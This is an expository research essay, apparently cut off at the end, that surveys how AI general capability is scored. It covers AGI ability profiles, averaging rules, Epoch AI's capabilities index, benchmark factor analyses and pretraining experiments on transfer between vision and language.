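The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew from a century of test results. The scores for each ability, out of ten, are:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
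| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Vision and hearing account for 10 points of the 30-point gap between the two models. In vision, GPT-5 scored two of the four points for perceiving images and video, two of the three for generating them, and none of the three that cover visual reasoning and scanning a complex scene. In hearing, it received full marks for recognising speech and most of the marks for a natural voice, but none for rhythm, musical judgment or telling speech sounds apart.

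People grade the models against descriptions of tasks instead of giving them a fixed set of questions. That makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test, but two graders can reasonably disagree, and people have to repeat the grading for every new model. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published profiles include no model from 2026.

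Strength in one ability can also hide a weakness in another. Developers make up for missing long-term memory by letting a model reread huge amounts of text, and for unreliable recall by giving it a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that people who mistake them for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. Because a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to remember what happened the day before, they recommend publishing its score for each ability, not just the total.

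### Why the averaging rule matters

Suppose a model scores 90 for language, 90 for mathematics and 30 for vision. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, which penalises uneven scores. A third option is to report only the lowest score.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 30 | 70 | 62 | 30 |
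| 90, 90, 60 (better vision) | 80 | 79 | 60 |
| 100, 100, 30 (better language and mathematics) | 77 | 67 | 30 |

Doubling the vision score raises the arithmetic mean of the ability scores by 10 points, the geometric mean by 16 and the minimum by 30. The arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability fully offset weakness in another, while the minimum allows no offset. Choosing a rule therefore means taking a position on whether weak vision holds back the whole system.

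Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean that Hendrycks and colleagues use. The alternative is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the n scores. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the minimum as p approaches −∞. Fourati averages the result over all p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (one percentage point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

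A perfect vision score would add 6 points to GPT-5's arithmetic mean but raise its geometric mean only from about 16% to 17%, because its score for storing memories is zero. Raising that zero to 30%, which Fourati also simulates, would add only 3 points to the arithmetic mean but raise the geometric mean to roughly 55%.

Much of that leap depends on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If the replacement were 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would start at about 39%. Fourati also argues that the stricter totals are close to the models' scores on two hard reasoning benchmarks, such as GPT-5's 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, since there is no reason percentages on different tests should match.

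The right measure of general capability depends on the work a system is meant to do. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define generality as a model's expected performance across a chosen range of tasks, so the importance of vision depends on how many of those tasks need it. They add that an average alone is not enough, because two systems can have the same mean even if one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at trivial ones.

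### Four axes and human scores

A version of the ECI from August 2026 gives each model four capability numbers instead of one, and adds human test-takers ranging from average people to committees of experts. Most people find ARC-AGI easy but do no better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the reverse, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests.

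Each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities, and a weighted sum takes the place of C in the formula. The researchers named the axes after seeing which benchmarks defined them:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, Visual Physics Comprehension Test | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group |
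| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unclear, since the tests are missing results for current models |

Vision did not form a separate axis. The Visual Physics Comprehension Test fell on the same axis as the abstract puzzles. The two may draw on a common ability, but it is at least as likely that there were too few visual tests to separate them.

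Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and repeated runs at first produced different axes. The researchers had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as non-experts on every axis and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the leading models still scored below average people on fluid intelligence.

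The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, so that no strength can offset a weakness. The program could not find a stable solution. A compromise between this rule and the weighted sum worked only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well than the weighted sum alone. This is some evidence for letting strengths offset weaknesses on existing benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about jobs such as housework, which combine abilities that most benchmarks test separately.

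### What one point is worth

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI can support such a claim. Each degree on a thermometer marks the same rise in temperature, but a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not necessarily 50% better at mathematics than one who scores 4.

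In the ECI, the distances between models come from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores equally well and would space the models differently. The essay treats this as a minor problem because the broad picture would barely change. Its larger concern is the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models. Even a perfect scale for answering benchmark questions might be a distorted scale of the capability people care about.

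Three hypothetical models, released a year apart with ECI values of 130, 140 and 150, would seem to show steady progress. But when Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If the first model can handle one-hour tasks, the others can handle tasks of about 4 and 16 hours, so progress seems to accelerate sharply, even though the models rank in the same order on both scales. Taking hours as a literal measure of progress also has odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, so that single update would count for more than all earlier progress in AI.

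Defenders of the index can reply that it still ranks models and shows when a trend changes. The essay largely accepts the point about ranking, since a higher score usually indicates more ability. But the ranking of models with different strengths depends on which tests are included. Ho and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models did better on GeoBench than their overall capability predicted, and that several Claude models did worse. Adding more visual benchmarks like GeoBench would probably move Gemini up the ranking and Claude down, even if neither changed.

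Epoch AI also holds that a change in the slope of the index shows faster or slower progress. This is true of a sudden change if true capability is a smooth function of the index. If the index's growth jumps from 5 points a year to 10, any smooth rescaling will also show growth doubling at that moment, because it stretches growth just before and just after the jump by the same factor. A gradual change in slope could come from the choice of scale alone, as the three imaginary models show.

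Even a sudden change in the index's trend can mislead if the tests change at the same time as the models. In 2024, reasoning models arrived together with many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, so a change in the trend at that point could reflect faster progress, tests that suited the new models, or both. Noise can also look like acceleration. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

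Comparing the speed of progress in vision and mathematics is difficult because a ten-point gain on a vision test has no known equivalent on a mathematics test. It is safer to compare the dates when a model first matched skilled people on each test. The order of those dates does not depend on how either test spaces its scores, but it does depend on which tests are chosen.

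## Whether scores in different domains rise together

Models that do well on vision usually also do well on mathematics, which researchers can check even without a common scale for the two. In most collections of benchmark scores, a single dimension accounts for at least half of the differences between models. But few of these collections contain any visual tests, and unrelated abilities can produce the same pattern if they all improve over time.

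### Correlations and components

Imagine that five models take three tests:

| Model | Language | Mathematics | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 50 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It ranges from −1, when one set falls in step with the other's rise, to 1, when both rise in step. Language and mathematics correlate at 0.95 here, and vision correlates with each of them at 0.63. The lower figure is mostly due to model E, which leads in language and mathematics but is average at vision. Without E, language and vision would correlate at 0.96. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models on each test, so the gaps between their scores don't affect it.

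Principal component analysis summarises all the correlations at once. It puts the tests on a common scale and then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. Here the weights are 0.61 for language, 0.61 for mathematics and 0.52 for vision. This sum, the first principal component, accounts for 83% of the variation in the table. The second component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, which here is 15% of the total variation. Its weights are 0.86 for vision and −0.36 for each of the others, so it separates models like D, whose vision scores are higher than their overall level suggests, from models like E.

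With three tests, the first component holds at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random, and with few models it can hold much more by chance. Researchers check for this with parallel analysis. They generate many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one and keep a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in, say, 95% of them. For five models and three tests, the threshold for the first component is about 81% of the variation, which it only just passes. The second component falls far short.

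Many of the studies use factor analysis, a related method that sets aside variation specific to one test. Its factors are the equivalent of components. If all the tests depend strongly on the same factor, researchers call it a general factor.

### One component dominates

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with medians of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. The analysis covered 17 benchmarks, although Epoch AI also gives the number as 15, and each pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the 0.68 does not compare vision with everything else.

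In a separate analysis of the benchmark scores behind its capabilities index, Epoch AI found that the first component explained about half the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight on this component, and most of the weights were similar. Twelve benchmarks made up 80% of the total weight, and only one of them, the game benchmark BALROG, can include images.

Other researchers have found an even larger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a public leaderboard from July 2026 with 421 suitable entries, some of them the same model at different reasoning settings. Only 96 entries had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Among these, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the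 variance, or 9.53 tests' worth, compared with a threshold of 1.79 from random data. The second component accounted for 0.91 tests' worth, below its threshold of 1.57.

Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites earlier work by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% for 591 models. Krakauer notes that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% in human intelligence tests.

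| Study | Models or entries | Tests | Share of variance | Tests with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | None |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | None |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% | None |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | None |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% | A few |

The only collection with visual tests has the smallest share. This is weak evidence that vision is more separate than other abilities, because the collections differ in many other ways. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which probably makes its table look more orderly than the real scores are. Zhu's leaderboard had one test with pictures, MMMU-Pro, but Zhu left it out of the main analysis because requiring it would have cut the 96 entries to at most 66.

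Epoch AI's second component is the one that sets vision apart. Its largest weights are:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
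| Visual Physics Comprehension Test | Predicting where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest values on this component are all versions of Claude and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI, which is why Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". Because all the weights of the first component are positive, the second must have some negative weights, so the mixture of signs is not informative by itself, but the way the tests are grouped is. Video and computer use have opposite signs, even though both can require a model to look at a screen. Either they require different visual skills, or models do much of the computer work through text commands. The component only just reaches the threshold from random data, and the ten models that define it date from 2024 and 2025, so it may not describe current models.

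### How a shared trend creates a correlation

Suppose that a model's score in each of two skills is the sum of a trend, which depends only on its release date, and noise, which is independent for each skill. Across all models, the trend has a variance of 4 and the noise in each skill has a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 5. The two scores have only the trend in common, so their covariance is 4, and the correlation is:

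4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

Among models released on the same date, the trend is the same and only the noise differs, so the correlation between the two skills is zero. A developer could improve one skill by any amount without affecting the other.

For twelve unrelated skills of this kind, the first component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.8) / 12, or 82%, of the variance, slightly more than Zhu found for twelve real benchmarks. A large first component therefore doesn't prove that the abilities have anything in common beyond improving over time.

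Suppose the two skills are vision and mathematics, and a forecaster sees that a model's vision score is 5 points above average. If the forecaster doesn't know when the model came out, they should expect its mathematics score to be 4 points above average. Once they know the date, the vision score no longer helps them predict the mathematics score.

Real scores have strong trends over time, and Epoch AI warns that this will produce high correlations between benchmarks with results over many years. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on five benchmarks.

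Release date does not fully explain why scores rise together. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive. When Zhu made a similar adjustment, the largest of three factors explained 59.6% of the variance that the tests share, down from 74.5%. The uncertainty in this change is wide, from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. With one entry per model instead of one per reasoning setting, the fall was 24 points. So models that are unusually good for their date at one kind of text task tend to be unusually good at others, but neither analysis included vision.

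Krakauer also split the models by period and repeated the analysis on four text benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as specialisation, because it coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. That could be right, but four models are far too few to show it, as Krakauer acknowledges. If four models had random scores on four tests, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average. Leading models were also close to the ceiling on some of these tests by then, which left little real difference between their scores to correlate. When Krakauer instead kept adding models to a single pool, the first component never explained less than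 90% of the variance.

### Whether the general factor is an ability

Like release date, a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (adjustable weights), can raise many scores together. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance across 19 language and logic tasks, and argues that it is largely a stand-in for size. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the correlation remained.

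Kearns then fitted a model in which size contributes to several abilities, and the dominant factor split into factors that explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the variance. Kearns had also converted the scores to a different scale, and that conversion seems to have caused the split rather than the control for size, because a version with converted scores and no information about size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The split is therefore weaker evidence against a single ability than it looks. Zhu, using different data and a different way of dividing up the variance, found that a similar conversion raised the first factor's share to 92%. The exact percentages in these studies depend heavily on such choices.

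The number of factors also varies between studies. Zhu lists one earlier study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60, and notes that different rules for keeping a factor give different answers. Krakauer argues that specialised groups of abilities lie beneath the general one, partly because most correlations turn negative after removing the first component, but the removal makes this almost inevitable. When all the weights are nearly equal, what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. They are competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with simple programming.

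In *AI Cartography*, the largest study of this kind, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed over 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on six text benchmarks, instead of their total scores. They found a strong general factor that barely changed when they sampled different questions. They preferred a structure with a general factor plus a smaller one for each benchmark, because neither a single factor nor a separate ability for each benchmark explained the answers well enough.

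Some pairs of questions were still more closely related than that structure predicted. Flexible versions of the analysis fitted well even after the researchers shuffled questions between benchmarks at random, so the benchmarks' names were a poor guide to which questions belonged together. Many of the 4,000 models are slightly altered or merged copies of a few originals, so ordinary statistics, which treat the models as independent, make the results look more certain than they are.

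After Hardy and colleagues adjusted for these influences, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.86, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A general factor can separate strong models from weak ones but be of little use for ranking the strongest, which is the most practical problem for someone comparing the best models.

Ho and colleagues, who built Epoch AI's index, say that models probably have a range of skills, and that one could lead in coding while another leads in tasks with pictures. They defend using a single number because it predicts most scores well, and Zhu's work supports this. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven tests. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors raised this only to 81%. With methods based on decision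 trees, the extra factors made the predictions worse. One number therefore summarises these text and agentic tests well, whatever causes the pattern.

The ADeLe Team, which developed another method of profiling models, raises an objection that is harder to answer. Factor analysis can detect only differences between models, so if every model has an ability, or every model lacks it, the scores don't vary and the analysis can't detect the ability. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. A test of this ability would therefore contribute nothing to a component based on those two models, however important memory is for general AI. For the same reason, a first component that explains 90% of the variance does not mean that models are 90% of the way to being general.

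The ADeLe Team instead defines 18 abilities in advance and rates how much of each a task demands. This avoids relying on whichever models are available, but people have to choose the right abilities. The published version covers language models but not yet vision.

### Tests that use pictures

Several studies of vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, mostly compare visual tasks with each other, not with mathematics or coding. *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports that describing pictures and answering questions about them depend mainly on one factor. *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders* (2025) describes an analysis of the Cambrian-1 models that instead sorted benchmarks into four groups: general questions, knowledge, reading text and charts, and tasks that depend most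 on vision.

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that scores on 13 tasks correlated at 0.66 on average across 45 models. The average correlation fell to 0.09 after controlling for each model's average score on the other tasks, but it was still 0.38 between tasks of the same type. A model's overall quality therefore explains most of the agreement between these tasks, and a smaller part is specific to each task type.

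Such correlations are weaker among the best models. In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the top 50 and bottom 50 models on MMBench, which covers skills such as reading text in pictures, judging positions and recognising celebrities. Most pairs of skills correlated above 0.6 in the bottom group, and nearly all correlated less in the top group. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak models lack basic abilities that every task needs, so gaining those abilities raises all their scores together. Even the four tests of mathematics with pictures that they compared did not agree especially well. The lower correlations in the top group are the relevant ones for forecasts, which concern the leading models.

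Scores on visual tests can also depend on language ability. In *DatBench* (2026), researchers gave 27 small models the questions from many visual benchmarks without the pictures. Models could answer 72% of the questions in the "general" category. Some questions needed only common knowledge, such as the number of stages in a mosquito's development. Others could be guessed. For example, a model asked the colour of a toilet answered white. A better language model scores higher on questions like these without being any better at interpreting images, which creates a correlation between vision and language scores.

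Tests that are harder to answer from text alone tend to show weaker connections:

- In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), most of 20 standard benchmarks correlated positively with each other. Skill at the video game Super Mario Bros. had correlations near zero, or slightly below, with tests of language and coding.
- *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) adapts tests of human visual ability. Total scores correlated at 0.02 with a benchmark of reading text in pictures and at −0.49 with one of mathematics with pictures. Some of its individual tests, however, correlated above 0.9 with broad benchmarks.
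- Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker has to complete a pattern of shapes. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks.

These results suggest that some visual skills are largely separate from what most benchmarks measure, but the estimates are imprecise. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68. Unreliable scores also pull correlations towards zero. If half the variation on a test is luck, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.57, even when the other test is perfectly reliable. On another picture task in the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores varied widely across three identical runs, with an average of 0.41 out of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.38. The researchers who tested Super Mario also name high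 variance as a likely reason for its low correlations.

Some forecasts run in the opposite direction, from language to vision. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) describes a way to predict a vision-language model's scores from its language model's scores on text tests before any training on pictures, and from the amount of multimodal data it then received. Because the text scores come first in this method, they can be used to forecast visual ability, but not the other way around.

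### One ability or many bought separately

The dominant component fits both of Epoch AI's explanations, the "deep" one, in which a single ability underlies the others, and the "contingent" one, in which developers invest in each ability separately. But the two differ greatly in how well an advance in vision would predict progress in other abilities.

In the deep world, a vision score is an imperfect measure of a single general ability. A model that sees much better than others of its date should therefore also be better at mathematics and coding, including on tests that nobody has run yet, and breakthroughs in vision alone should not occur. In the contingent world, such a model's vision score mainly reflects what its developer chose to fund. Strong vision may still predict strong mathematics, because a company that can afford one can probably afford the other. But it could also predict weaker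 mathematics, if the company moved people and chips from mathematics to vision.

A mixture of the two is more likely than either extreme. In that case, the useful number is the correlation between vision and other abilities among models of the same date. If the correlation between vision and mathematics were 0.3, a model one standard deviation above its contemporaries in vision would, on average, be 0.3 standard deviations above them in mathematics. None of these studies reports the correlation for vision. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.71 among five text benchmarks after removing the trend, but the results for Raven's matrices and Super Mario suggest that the correlation for vision could be much lower.

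Claudiness is only slight evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, may be stronger evidence. Developers would have less reason to buy such data if a single ability determined performance in every domain. But this is not conclusive either, because a company might buy data for one industry and find that it improves the model's work in many others.

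To separate the explanations, Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that they could not have practised, and checking whether their scores follow the general component. In the deep world they should, while in the contingent world there should be little connection. But outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract the most attention, which makes weak connections look more common than they are.

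For vision, a good version of this test would use new pictures and questions that models cannot answer from the text alone. It would compare dozens of models of similar age and size, and run each enough times to average out luck. A correlation near zero would count heavily against the deep world. A high correlation would be harder to interpret, because the best-funded developers train on more data of every kind, and some of it may resemble even an unusual test. Ruling this out requires an experiment that changes only a model's visual training.

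## What training experiments show about transfer between vision and language

In experiments on small models, researchers train several copies that differ only in how much text or how many images they receive, then test every copy on both. Training on text helps a model with images, but training on images does little for its abilities with text, apart from one kind of spatial reasoning.

### How a language model takes in images

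A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and learns by predicting the next token. To give the same network an image, developers cut the image into small squares and convert each square into a vector of the same length. The network can then process these image tokens alongside text. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 14-by-14-pixel squares becomes 256 image tokens.

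The cheaper way to build such a model is to attach a vision encoder, a network already trained to recognise images, to a finished language model. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model on text alone. Then they froze both the language model and the encoder, and used a million captioned images to train a small network that connects the two. Finally, they trained the combined model on 3.5 million questions and instructions, 2 million of which came with images. The language model learns almost everything from text in this process.

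Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge general collection of data. In native multimodal pretraining, a single network learns from text and images together from the start. With an attached encoder, researchers can test whether language helps vision by varying the text and holding the visual training constant. Native pretraining makes it easier to test whether vision helps language, which requires varying the images and measuring the text scores.

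### Adding one ability to another

The most direct test of transfer in both directions is *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford. They trained models with 2.3 billion parameters on three tasks: predicting ordinary web text, writing captions for stock photographs (visual understanding) and producing photographs from captions (visual generation). In each series, every model received 50 billion tokens of one task plus 0, 12.5, 33, 75 or 200 billion tokens of another.

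| 50 billion tokens of | Up to 200 billion added tokens of | Effect on the first ability |
|---|---|---|
| Visual understanding | Text | Clear improvement |
| Visual generation | Text | Clear improvement |
| Text | Visual understanding | Slight decline |
| Visual generation | Visual understanding | Clear improvement |
| Text | Visual generation | Little change |
| Visual understanding | Visual generation | Little change |

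Adding text to the training data raised scores on all four groups of visual tests, most of all on tests that need outside knowledge and tests of reading text and charts in images. Some of this gain may reflect better reading rather than better vision, because the test questions are in English and a model trained only on captions may not understand them. But added text also reduced the model's errors when it generated images without captions, which better reading can't explain.

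The last two rows of the table suggest that the gains didn't come simply from more training, although the additions made training up to five times as long. Another 200 billion tokens of image generation left the other abilities about the same. The pattern was also the same when the researchers replaced the vision encoder, which had been trained on captioned images, with raw pixels.

The researchers attribute the decline in text scores largely to the captions, whose wording is very different from ordinary web text. That is plausible, but another of their experiments suggests a second cause. They trained models on equal amounts of text and images, mostly without captions, and varied how complicated the images were. They then measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Compared with training on the text alone,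 stock photographs raised perplexity by 0.075 and video raised it by 0.052. These increases are small, since perplexity was around 16 in the study's longer runs, but there were few captions that could have caused them. The researchers attribute them to text and complex images competing for the network's limited capacity.

Images of a single plain colour had the opposite effect and lowered perplexity by 0.211. This improvement can't come from knowledge of the visual world, because a plain rectangle contains almost none. The effect also depended on the network's architecture. The models in these experiments used separate feed-forward layers (which process each token on its own) for text and images, but shared the attention layers (which combine information from different tokens). Plain images raised perplexity by 0.272 when text and images shared every layer, and had no effect when they shared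 none. The effect of images on language therefore varies, and changing the architecture can even reverse it.

### Removing one concept at a time

Real photographs and captions mix thousands of concepts, which makes it hard to tell what has transferred. The Meta researchers therefore built a second experiment from computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, such as a red cube behind a small green cylinder. Each scene came with a caption, some questions and answers, and a request to draw it. They could remove a concept from one kind of training and leave it in the others. For example, they trained one model to answer questions about yellow objects but never to draw them. They compared it with a model trained on yellow objects in both tasks and a model trained without any yellow objects.

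Colours and shapes did not transfer between understanding and drawing in either direction. A model that could answer questions about yellow objects drew them no better than a model that had never encountered yellow. Size, number and position transferred from understanding to drawing, so a model that had learned "behind and to the right" from questions could partly apply it when drawing. Of these three, only number also transferred from drawing to understanding, and only slightly.

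The researchers then trained the models briefly on material that included the missing concept. Models that had already learned to draw a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it much faster than models with no earlier training on it, and their average accuracy during this period was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. Drawing had taught them something they could not use to answer questions until the new training connected it to words. Ordinary benchmarks would miss this, so "little change" in the table above may hide some useful learning. Learning to understand a colour first did not give models a head start in drawing it.

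These results concern transfer between two visual tasks, and the test had only 100 questions or drawing requests per concept. They still show that a network can learn a concept in one task and be unable to use it in another, even when both tasks share weights and use the same word for it.

### What the larger runs confirmed

The researchers next trained models with 13.5 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion are active for any one token, on 2 trillion tokens. Each comparison changed one design choice:

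| Run | Text accuracy | Visual understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% text, 25% understanding, 25% generation | 52.9% | 41.4% |
| 70% text, 25% understanding, 5% generation | 54.3% | 43.1% |
| First mixture, but with images only after 60% of training | 51.8% | 40.7% |

The second run had more text than the first, so its higher text score was expected. Its visual score is more informative because it rose by 1.7 points with no additional training in visual understanding. Either the extra text or the reduction in image generation training helped, and the smaller experiments suggest it was the text. The model also followed captions slightly better when generating images, despite having a fifth as much training in that task.

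The third run received as many image tokens as the first, but all in the last 40% of training, and did worse on both measures. In smaller models, the researchers found a likely reason for the worse visual result, which they call "vision laziness". The longer a model had trained on text alone, the less it attended to the image when answering a question, and the more it relied on what usually goes with the words. If this also affects large models, some of their visual weakness comes from the order of training rather than the difficulty of vision, and a developer could remove that part fairly suddenly by changing the order.

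The researchers did not repeat the series of additions at this size or train a large model on text alone. The larger runs therefore support the recommended mixture but can't show whether images help or harm language in a 13.5-billion-parameter model.

### What images add to text, and what they cost

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong trained models of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. Every model received 250 billion tokens of text. Some received only text, while others also received 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens from captioned images and documents that mix images with text. The largest amount is 0.3 multimodal tokens for each text token.

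They then gave the models 16 tests without images. One of these, SpatialEval, includes finding a way through a maze and working out positions on a map, both described entirely in words.

| Active parameters | All 16 tests, text only | All 16 tests, with images | SpatialEval, text only | SpatialEval, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 22.8 | 22.3 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| 128 million | 25.0 | 24.7 | 27.9 | 30.2 |
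| 340 million | 30.4 | 30.2 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| 590 million | 33.6 | 34.3 | 29.9 | 38.9 |
| 874 million | 37.3 | 36.7 | 32.7 | 33.1 |
| 3 billion | 44.8 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 41.4 |

Training with images barely changed the average score, but it improved spatial reasoning. Wu and colleagues conclude that this advantage grows with model size, which the scores only partly support. The two smallest models gained little or nothing, but among the other four, the gain was largest at 590 million parameters and almost vanished at 874 million.

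Single scores on this test are also unreliable. The largest text-only model scored 40.3 shortly before the end of its training and 36.0 at the end, a drop nearly as large as the gain from images. The effect is believable because it is consistent. In each of the four larger sizes, the models trained with images beat the text-only model at all three ratios. These 12 comparisons are not independent, however, because each size has only one text-only model, so one unusually low score would skew three comparisons.

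The gain, if real, may come from the text in the multimodal data rather than from the images. The models learned to predict captions and other text, and captions describe the locations of things more often than most writing does. Training a model on the same captions without the images would show how much the images contributed, but Wu and colleagues report no such comparison.

They did estimate what the images cost. Suppose that a text-only training run uses 100 units of compute. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so adding 0.3 multimodal tokens for each text token raises the cost to 130 units. The mixed model would then predict text slightly better than the text-only model does. To find the cost of merely matching it, Wu and colleagues fitted curves to all their runs and got a factor of 0.899:

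100 × 1.3 × 0.899 ≈ 117

Including images therefore takes about 17% more compute to reach the same text loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text. At ratios of 0.1 and 0.2, the increase is about 5% and 10%.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of transfer. Of the 117 units of training, 90 go to text and 27 to multimodal data. The 27 units replace 10 units of text training, so for predicting text, a unit of multimodal training is as useful as a little over a third of a unit of text. Multimodal data does improve language somewhat, but a developer who wanted only better language would train on more text instead. The estimate assumes that the curves for all mixtures have the same shape, and reaching 117 units might require a different model size.

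On a fixed budget, a lab that trained a model on both text and visual data would get the text ability of a text-only run that used about 14% less compute. Researchers would make up the difference in about two months at the rate of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI once took from computer vision, a factor of 2.5 a year. Competition for compute during pretraining is therefore a weak reason to expect progress in vision to slow progress in language, at least at these ratios.

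Meta's models lost some text ability when they received more visual training, but these models on average did not. This is probably because images and captions made up as much as 80% of the tokens in Meta's experiments and at most 23% here.

### Reasoning that carries over from text to images

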